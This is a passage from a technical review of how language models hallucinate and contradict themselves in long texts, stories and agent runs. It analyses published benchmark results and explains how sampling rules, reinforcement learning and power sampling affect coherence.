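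In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues sampled two answers to each SimpleQA question from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model then checked whether its two answers were consistent and gave no answer if they were not. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and otherwise picks from many wrong answers. Both samples are right only a quarter of the time, and two wrong samples rarely match, so the check removes half of the correct answers along with nearly all of the errors.

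Comparing repeated answers can't expose an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. This can happen when the model has learned a common misconception, or when the program always takes the most probable token. It also happened with the questions about scientists. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, Hu and colleagues measured how often a detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Semantic entropy did so 52.8% of the time, and SelfCheckGPT, which also compares repeated samples, 58.0%. A program that compared the answer with the profiles of both scientists did so 98.7% of the time.

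### Rates in recent models

Published hallucination rates show that models still often make up answers to difficult factual questions when they answer without looking anything up. These rates aren't a direct test of the lower bound, because they come from models that have had post-training and because nobody has reported how many of the tested facts appear only once in the training data.

In the SimpleQA experiment, some prompts offered 75% of the credit for declining to answer, which makes an answer worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. All four models scored lower than they would have by declining every question, so more than a quarter of their answers must have been wrong.

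AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer a question correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, this rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are second-hand figures for models released earlier in 2026, and all three developers have since announced newer models.

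GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, gave wrong answers to about 37%, and declined to answer only about 6%. The 86% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers.

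## Measured contradictions in long texts, reasoning and agent runs

Measuring how often a model contradicts itself in long texts takes many texts and a careful reader for each one, since hallucination rates don't show it. Several groups tried this with fiction in 2026. They tested only post-trained systems, so the results describe the products people use better than they describe next-token prediction.

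### Two thousand story prompts

In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues built ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. A checking program built on OpenAI's o4-mini scans each story for five categories of error. It collects suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of any contradiction.

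The main measure is the number of contradictions per 10,000 words, calculated for each story and then averaged over all of a model's stories. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average words per story | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
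| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |
| LongAlign-13B-64k | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 |

The checker found an average of 0.09 contradictions per GPT-5 story, so it must have found none in at least 91% of the stories. That share is far higher than the minimum guaranteed by the limit calculated from excess loss. But ConStory-Bench includes no base models, and GPT-5 reasoned before it wrote, so the result doesn't show how much of this consistency comes from next-token training.

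Most models wrote much less than the prompts asked for, which makes them hard to compare. GPT-4o had as few contradictions per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. The averaging also gives a lot of weight to very short stories, because one contradiction in 500 words counts as 20 per 10,000 words. If we divide all of LongAlign's contradictions by all of its words, its rate falls from 3.7 to about 1.2. MiniMax then has the highest rate, at about 2.6.

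Repeated errors of one kind also count as a single error. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) follows the benchmark's released code, which counts how many of the 19 types of error occur in a story. A story in which three characters each have two different ages would therefore score one.

For most models, the most common errors were about details such as names, appearances and quantities, usually followed by errors about time and plot. Most models also had higher error rates in stories written from a bare premise than in the other three kinds. The model has to generate nearly all of the facts in these stories, so it may have more of them to keep consistent.

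The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. The relationship was close for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with a correlation of 0.973, but much looser for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.478. A constant rate of contradictions per word would produce this pattern. It is also the main assumption behind LeCun's argument that the chance of an error-free text falls exponentially. If contradictions occur independently and at the measured rates, the chance that a text has none is:

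| Model | 10,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 89% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 0.6% |

The 100,000-word figures extrapolate far beyond the lengths Li and colleagues tested. They do show that a model can look reliable in a lengthy short story and still be very unlikely to finish a novel without a contradiction.

### How much the checker misses

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 55% of them. It did best on errors of detail, finding 62.5%, and worst on errors of narration and style, finding 35%.

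Two professional writers of web novels read the same stories and did much worse. Li and colleagues report their detection rate as 17.1% in one part of the paper and 13.9% in another. The writers received a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they can't have read very closely. Their detection rate probably reflects hurried reading more than what an editor could find.

The checker also raised 72 flags that didn't match a planted error, or 0.36 per story. These may be false alarms, but they may also be real mistakes by the Qwen3 model, since the checker found 0.27 contradictions per story in that model's ordinary output. If they were mostly false alarms, many of the few contradictions reported for the best models, such as GPT-5, could be false alarms too.

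In the test, 88% of the checker's flags were correct and it found 55% of the errors. If it performed equally well on the models' own errors, the true rates would be about 1.6 times the reported ones, raising GPT-5 from 0.11 to 0.18 contradictions per 10,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.52 to 0.84. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than a model's own, which would make the correction larger. But the reported rates could also overstate contradictions, because the checker makes no allowance for plot twists and other deliberate reversals, and it counts abandoned subplots as errors.

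### Where contradictions appear

Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. The average positions they report seem lower at first. For contradictions about geography, the passage labelled as the original fact comes 20% of the way through on average, and the passage labelled as the contradiction 39%. These averages are 19 percentage points apart, but the average distance between the two passages is 31 points, so the passage labelled as the contradiction must come first in some pairs.

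The average position of whichever passage comes later is half the sum of the two positions and the distance between them. This is 45% for geography, and between 40% and 51% for six of the seven types of error with published positions. The exception is a confused point of view, such as a slip from "she" to "I", where both passages usually come early and close together.

Even these corrected positions are early. If the two passages of a contradiction fell at random points in a story, the later one would come 67% of the way through on average. Stories establish many of their facts near the beginning, which may explain part of the difference. The checker may also miss more contradictions towards the end of a story.

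Models often contradict something they wrote well before the previous paragraph. Li and colleagues found gaps of about 30% of the text's length for contradictions about geography and dates, and 23–25% for names, quantities and characters' memories. In a 9,000-word story, a 30% gap is about 2,700 words, which is more than the distance in the example of Anna's brother.

They also tested whether models are less certain when they contradict themselves. Using two smaller Qwen3 models, they compared entropy per step in the erroneous passages with the average for the whole text:

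| Model | Whole text (bits) | Erroneous passages (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1.07 | 1.28 | 19% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 1.14 | 1.28 | 12% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models tend to err when they are uncertain, and suggest that a program could run extra checks whenever entropy rises. The difference in entropy is real but modest, and it could arise because a passage containing a name, a date or a distance is harder to predict than one in which somebody opens a door, whether or not the details are right. A fairer test would compare wrong details with right ones, which the published comparison doesn't do.

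### Stories up to 12,000 words

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same checker to test *ConWriter*, a program that supervises a model while it writes a story one scene at a time. ConWriter keeps fixed facts, such as a character's traits, separate from changing ones, such as where each character is. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. It then checks the draft against this list, rewrites only the sentences that conflict with it, and adds the scene to its memory once no serious conflict remains.

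The tests covered minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words, with 20 stories for each setting. At 12,000 words, ConWriter reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 0.66 to 0.33 contradictions per 10,000 words, which corresponds to a drop from about 16 contradictions to about 8 across 20 stories.

Some of the larger percentages are based on very few contradictions. At 3,000 words, the rate for Qwen3.5-Plus fell by 79% with ConWriter, from 0.166 to 0.035. Judging by the averages, each of these rates comes from a single contradiction. The one with ConWriter was in a story of about 14,000 words, while the one without it was in a story of about 3,000, so it added much less to the rate.

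When models wrote without ConWriter, the rate of contradictions showed no steady rise between 3,000 and 12,000 words. Qwen3-32B scored 0.47 at 3,000 words, 1.20 at 6,000 and 0.37 at 12,000, but the scores vary widely with only 20 stories per setting. On average, ConWriter's advantage over unsupervised writing shrank as stories got longer.

### Up to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen extended the measurements to novel-length texts, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model than any in ConStory-Bench. They first had to deal with a counting problem, because a language model that reads a whole book and lists its contradictions lists fewer per word as the book gets longer. In a trial with 20 prompts, the judge flagged an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The rate per 10,000 words appeared to halve between the shortest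 and longest stories, even though the writing had not improved.

Wan and Chen say this happened because the judge could not list every contradiction in such a long text. To fix this, they put a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge still reads everything, but it reports a contradiction only if the later of the two passages comes after the marker. So it checks about the same amount of text for errors however long the book is, and compares that text with everything before it. The one exception is abandoned subplots, which the judge looks for throughout the book.

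The judge might still miss contradictions between distant parts of a book. To test this, Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements, some about 100,000 words apart, and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, flagged all 120. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93% of such contradictions in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in longer ones. The inserted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so this result doesn't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro also finds subtle contradictions.

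The judge also flags too much. It reported 25% of the 24 consistent inserted pairs as contradictions of the type under test and 79% as errors of some kind, mostly changes of style caused by the insertion. On average, it assigned each real contradiction to about four types.

The totals depend heavily on the choice of judge. Both studies had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories in a single pass from a bare premise. The ConWriter tests, with o4-mini as the judge, found 1.3 contradictions per 10,000 words in five stories with a 12,000-word minimum. Wan and Chen found 9.3 per 10,000 words in stories of about 9,400 words when they counted every report, and 6.2 when they counted each type of error only once per story. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two studies' figures, but we can't tell where from either study. Comparisons within one study are much safer than any absolute rate.

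The comparison across lengths uses two ways of writing a book chapter by chapter. In the first, the model sees an outline and a running summary, which it rewrites after every chapter. In the second, called NstAgent, it sees the outline and a structured record of characters, past events and promises that the plot has yet to keep. It can also search earlier chapters. The table gives the contradictions that the judge reported per 10,000 words:

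| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Rates rose between 10,000 and 20,000 words and then changed little. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the judge examines only 10,000 words of each story. In the shortest stories these include the opening chapters, which have little earlier text to contradict, while in longer stories they come only from the last chapters. From 20,000 to 100,000 words, the amount of earlier text grew about ninefold, but the rate with a running summary rose by less than a tenth.

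The number of contradictions therefore seems to keep growing roughly linearly with length well beyond the range of ConStory-Bench. This is evidence against the idea that contradictions level off in long texts because only a limited number of decisions matter. It is also evidence against runaway compounding, in which each contradiction would lead to more. If the last chapters are typical, a 100,000-word novel that GPT-5.6 Luna writes from a summary would contain about 90 contradictions by this judge's count, many of them minor and some false alarms.

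Neither method tests a model that simply continues its own text, because the prompt for each chapter leaves out the earlier chapters. The closest test uses 10,000-word stories, which Wan and Chen also had both models write in one pass, with every earlier sentence in the context. By the judge's count, the one-pass stories had 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 9.2 and 6.7 when the models wrote from an outline and a summary.

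Having the full text available gave models no visible advantage over having a summary of it. This is some evidence against the argument that prediction discourages self-contradiction, because that argument depends on the earlier statement being in the context. But the models that wrote from a summary also had a detailed outline, and good planning may have made up for what the summary left out.

In one of the novels, an error in the summary led to a contradiction. The plot involves a videotape that affects people born after 1990, so characters keep stating their dates of birth. Dr. Vale says in one chapter that she was born in 1961. The summary later gives "approximately 1963", and near the end the book gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. The model stayed consistent with the text it was given, but that text had changed. In NstAgent's version, the record includes the same year of birth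 for her after every update.

A record can also preserve mistakes. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent introduced a character as Bishop Armitage and renamed him Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The judge flagged 15 contradictions in that story and 6 in the version written from a summary. Wan and Chen picked the story as their method's worst case at that length, so it isn't typical. The failure resembles the snowballing errors that Zhang and colleagues found in short answers.

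### Variation between runs

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses "incoherence" to mean disagreement between separate samples, not self-contradiction within one. The researchers gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and checked whether it failed in the same way each time. By this measure, a model that wrote the same self-contradictory story on every run would count as perfectly consistent.

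They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error across all questions that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

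Squared error, one of the versions they tried, makes the calculation simple. Suppose a question has one right answer, and a model that misses it always picks the same wrong one:

| Behaviour over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Right nine times in ten | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes differ from its usual answer. A high value means that when a model fails, running it again may well give a different result, not that the model is unreliable overall.

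Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where a model fixes real software problems and is scored on which tests its code passes. On all the tasks, errors varied more from run to run on the questions where models reasoned longest or took the most actions.

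Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern by itself. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each science question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. They did the same in SWE-bench, splitting runs by number of actions. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

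This still doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A run may instead become long because the model has stopped making progress, much as repetition loops tend to start when a model is stuck on a problem. The researchers did not investigate the mechanism.

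Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but just as variable, or more so, on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers had a more predictable effect, reducing variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaving bias unchanged.

One of their experiments isolates next-token training. They trained small transformers with teacher forcing to copy the steps of an optimiser, a procedure that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models read and wrote the numbers as text. After training, each model had to continue from its own steps. Error-incoherence rose as the sequence got longer, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

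Larger models thus improved faster at knowing where to go than at getting there reliably. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in prose, where drift hardly shrank as models grew. The task has a single goal and a known best answer at every step, so it shows what teacher forcing can lead to in a simple case, but the result may not carry over to stories or conversations.

### Long tasks for agents

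An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking actions and reading their results, so it has many more chances to lose track than a model that writes one answer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. Individual jobs such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee were easy, but a full run could take more than 20 million tokens.

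Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed, for example after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and models rarely recovered from these failures. The failures weren't clearly connected to when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the results are best read as examples of how long runs can fail.

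More recent measurements show that agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives an estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

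If a fatal mistake were equally likely in every hour of human work, GPT-5 would have about an 82% chance of getting through each hour without one, and Claude Mythos Preview would have at least a 96% chance. LeCun's formula allows for such an improvement, but the improvement counts against his conclusion that long outputs are doomed.

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower limit with no useful upper limit. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, which affects the January figure for GPT-5. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and the model may finish them much sooner. The model still fails half the time on tasks of that length. Since the score depends on completing the task, an agent can contradict its own notes and still succeed.

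## How much coherence comes from sampling rules and later training

Unlike bare next-token predictors, the products in the story and agent tests have had post-training, and a program usually limits which tokens they can sample. Other experiments change one of these factors at a time.

The sampling rule alone can make a large difference. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested the base model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. With the same parameters, the model solved 39.0% of them using plain sampling and 63.1% using a rule that favours probable tokens.

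### Five possible next words

Suppose that after "The key was under the" a model gives nonzero probability to only five tokens. A program can change these probabilities in several ways before drawing a token. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

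| Next token | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 45% | 62.2% | 60% | 48.9% |
| rug | 30% | 27.7% | 40% | 32.6% |
| bed | 17% | 8.9% | 0 | 18.5% |
| moon | 6% | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |
| of | 2% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling in 2019. It improves on top-k by keeping fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few and more when it is spread out. In the story about Anna, suppose the model gives "Tom" 95% and "Peter" 2% after "her brother". Top-k with k = 2 would keep "Peter", even though the same setting removed "bed", a good option, in the sentence about the key. Top-p with p = 0.9 would keep only "Tom".

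These rules help because a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. If 40,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, their total probability is 0.4%. Plain sampling would then draw about four of them in every 1,000 tokens, and any one of them might make the text that follows incoherent. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes them all, provided they are the least probable tokens. It would also almost entirely prevent the switch to random words in Braverman and colleagues' hypothetical model, because each random word has a tiny probability.

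Truncated sampling is less effective against contradictions, because it can remove one only if the model already assigns it a low probability. DialoGPT, for example, gave "Alex" a slightly higher probability than the correct name, "Natasha", so any rule that favours probable tokens would have favoured the wrong name.

Favouring probable tokens too strongly also makes text repetitive. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) reports that 43% of the short word sequences in a model's continuations were repeats under greedy decoding, compared with 0.5% in human text. The most probable text can also be quite unlike ordinary text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, but its probability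 is only 0.08%, so nearly every real sequence includes some tails.

The coin example also weakens one of Welleck and colleagues' arguments against log loss. They found that, on real text, the model's most probable next word had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. But someone who knew the coin's exact odds would guess heads on every toss, although only 70% of tosses are heads. Similarly, the most probable word can repeat earlier words too often even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

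### The cost in diversity

Truncated sampling makes text more stable by excluding some of the things people write. In the example, top-p sampling will never put the key under the moon, although someone writing a fairy tale might. The truncated distribution would have infinite log loss on a real text that did so.

Lowering the temperature harms prediction less severely. If the five original probabilities are exactly right, entropy and average log loss are both 1.27 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the program writes more predictable text, with entropy falling to 0.92 nats, but it predicts real text less well, with log loss rising to 1.41 nats.

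Cao and colleagues measured this trade-off by running models at temperatures from 1.0 down to 0.8. Lower temperatures reduced the entropy that builds up in base models but raised the models' log loss on human text. The temperature at which entropy and log loss matched was similar across model sizes, which fits the finding that larger models drift almost as much as smaller ones.

They found that instruction tuning makes the same trade, lowering entropy but raising log loss. The largest instruction-tuned models ended with entropy below their log loss, so they were more certain of their own text than their predictions of human text justified. Larger models tended to change more, though not in every model family. Instruction tuning therefore makes models worse by the measure used in pretraining, even though it helps them write long, coherent answers. At least some of the stability of chatbots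 comes from moving away from the lowest log loss on human text.

This trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure that runs in a reasonable number of steps can match entropy to log loss without raising log loss. It replaces the model's probability p for each candidate token with one proportional to

p^(1+α) × exp(−αH),

where H is the entropy of everything the model would write after that token. When α is positive, a token that leads to very uncertain text loses probability, even if the token itself looks harmless.

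The procedure starts at the last position in the text and works backwards, choosing the α at each position that gives the lowest log loss on real text. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, so the best choice can't have a higher loss than the original. However, the proof assumes that someone can train predictors that estimate H accurately on new text, which is difficult because H depends on hundreds of tokens that the model hasn't written yet. Cao and colleagues think neural networks could plausibly learn to do it, but they call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million predictors.

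Ahmed and Singh developed EPIC, a practical method related to this one. It estimates the entropy of only the next few tokens, and only for candidates that could still be chosen. With a lookahead of four tokens, the entropy of its output closely followed the target, while top-k and top-p sampling consistently missed it.

They also had ChatGPT-5 compare stories written with other sampling rules to stories written with min-p sampling, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. EPIC won 58% of its comparisons, top-k 54% and top-p 51%. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 won none, because the text almost always turned into gibberish. EPIC's stories were also more varied than those from the other rules that produced readable text.

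On a subset of the GSM8K maths problems, EPIC scored 85.37% and greedy decoding 79.27%. All the published scores are multiples of 1/82, so the subset probably had 82 problems, of which EPIC solved five more than greedy decoding. That is weak evidence that looking ahead improves reasoning. We also wouldn't expect a lookahead of four tokens to prevent many contradictions, because confidently writing the wrong name doesn't make the next few words uncertain.

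### Missing real text and writing bad text

Next-token training puts up with a model that writes some bad text because of the direction in which it measures error. The excess loss is the KL divergence from the distribution of real documents, P, to the model's, Q, often called the forward KL. It is an average over real documents, so a model incurs a large penalty when it gives real text too little probability. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL:

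Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)].

This average is over the model's own documents, so the penalty is large when the model writes something that people almost never write. The two measures can disagree about which model is better:

| | Comedies | Tragedies | Contradictory stories | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real stories | 49.99% | 50% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 1.34 |
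| Model B | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Model A, which covers both kinds of story but contradicts itself in a fifth of them, scores much better on log loss. The reverse KL is better for model B, which hardly ever contradicts itself but also hardly ever writes a tragedy. The choice of measure matters only because real models have some error. With zero error, both measures would give the same perfect model.

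Developers can't compute the reverse KL to real text because it requires the true probability of whatever the model has written, which a collection of example documents doesn't provide. Training on a model's own output therefore needs another way to evaluate that output, such as a rule, a reward or a second model.

### Rules, rewards and teachers

Unlikelihood training uses a rule. For each token c that the rule marks as bad, it adds the penalty

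−ln [1 − p(c)].

The penalty is about 0.01 nats if the model gives the token a probability of 1%, and 2.3 nats if the probability is 90%. In one version, Welleck and colleagues had the model continue a text and then penalised the tokens in repeated phrases. This corrects the model in contexts it generated itself, which teacher forcing never does.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the same method to dialogue models. On questions that call for long answers, the share of repeated phrases within an answer fell from 61.7% to 5.5% under greedy decoding, while perplexity rose from 21.0 to 21.4, an increase in log loss of only about 0.02 nats per token. The method can thus remove most of a model's degenerate text while barely changing its log loss.

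Li and colleagues also used the penalty against contradictions and report that it made the models more consistent. This required labelled examples, because no simple rule can recognise a contradiction. The contradictory examples came from an existing dataset instead of the model's own output, so the method could miss kinds of contradiction that the dataset lacked.

Reinforcement learning replaces the rule with a reward for the whole response. A common version maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the trained model to the base model. Talwar and colleagues explain that the best possible result gives each response x a probability proportional to

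base(x) × exp[reward(x)/β],

and that training towards it minimises the reverse KL to this target. Suppose the base model contradicts itself in 20% of its stories, the reward is 1 for a consistent story and 0 for a contradictory one, and β is 0.25. In the target, only about 0.5% of stories contradict themselves. Comedies and tragedies keep their original proportions, so in principle this training need not reduce variety.

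In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to maths problems. On 120 problems from the AIME contest, the share of correct answers rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. But the trained model began 16 responses to the same problem in only 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Because the reward depended on the answer, it would discourage a contradiction only if the contradiction tended to lead to a wrong result.

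A teacher model can provide more detailed feedback. In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to predict text that a larger one wrote, which again minimises a forward KL. In the experiments on repetition, models trained to imitate a larger one looped far more than their teacher did. In distillation on the model's own outputs, the small model writes the text, the teacher assigns a probability to each token, and training lowers the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. If the student starts to repeat itself, the teacher can assign a low probability to the next repetition in that context. But this works only if the teacher would leave the loop, and after enough repetitions even a good predictor may assign a high probability to another one.

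### Does the base model already have the ability?

Karan and Du (2025) argue in *Reasoning with Sampling* that much of what later training seems to add in these results is already present in base models, and that a better way of sampling can bring it out. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole text to a power α and rescales. Low-temperature sampling does this separately for each token, which can give a different result.

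Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime. "No" is followed by one explanation, that 7 times 13 is 91, and this full answer has a probability of 40%. "Yes" is followed by one of three false explanations, and each of these full answers has a probability of 20%.

| | Starts with "No" | Starts with "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Low temperature, first word squared | 31% | 69% |
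| Power sampling, whole answers squared | 57% | 43% |

A low temperature makes the mistake more likely because "Yes" is the more probable first word. Power sampling favours "No" because the most probable complete answer begins with it. Power sampling therefore takes some account of what follows a word, which Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding models failed to learn to do.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. The program picks a random position in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. It repeats this many times, generating almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores on MATH500 and on a set of 164 programming problems called HumanEval were:

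| | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 74.0% | 56.1% |

On MATH500, a low temperature alone gave about half of the improvement that reinforcement learning did, and power sampling gave 86% of it. On the programming problems, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered, power sampling scored higher than the trained model. These scores don't directly measure coherence, because a solution can contradict itself and still reach the right answer. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, one of the three "base" models that Karan and Du tested, had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the two Qwen models.

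Talwar and colleagues dispute the explanation. They found that programs of this kind don't come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. *Power-SMC*, a version from early 2026 that its developers describe as 7 to 40 times faster, scored 70.6% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. A much simpler method, which wrote 16 answers in parallel and kept and copied only the four most probable after every 64 tokens, scored 70.0%.

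They also trained models on their own samples to minimise the reverse KL divergence to the power distribution, which avoids the approximate samplers. This raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's score to 78.4%, from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, but the base version collapsed into very short answers. A shorter text usually has a higher probability because its probability is the product of fewer numbers below one, so a method that faithfully favours probable texts also favours short ones.

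Much of the original claim holds despite this criticism, because the simple method also uses only the base model's own probabilities, with no reward or further training, and raises the score from 39.0% to 70.0%. The criticism does count against the idea that the text to which a base model assigns the highest overall probability is also its best writing. Sharpening can also hurt when a program combines several answers, since repeated samples may agree on the same wrong one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) discusses this risk.

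Power sampling did worse on harder problems that need longer solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025:

| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 0.6 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Power sampling also made the long solutions less coherent. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. A repeated line can be highly probable, so a method that searches for probable text may produce more repetition.

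### A few borrowed tokens

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much the base model improved with some tokens from the version trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, they compared the two models' most probable tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and elsewhere they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet the share of correct answers rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%).

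The first word accounted for part of this. The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word raised its score to 13.23%. The word was probably a cue to the kind of text the base model was continuing, much as a writer's style is a cue to the claims that will follow. It is unlikely to have added mathematical knowledge.

The later choices mattered more, and the base model alone did not make them well. When the program used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed, the score was only 14.74%. Using fixed rules to insert words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit either.

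The borrowed tokens also made the responses longer, from an average of 3,248 tokens for the base model alone to 6,217 for the mixed responses, almost as long as the trained model's. The base model could therefore continue a solution almost twice its usual length, and often reach the right answer, as long as a few of the tokens were chosen for it. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) similarly reports that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a small number of clustered positions where the model is uncertain about the next token.

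The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, while the trained model solved 61.4%. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the trained model less likely to produce some correct solutions. Generating text with the mixture takes more computation because both models run at every step.
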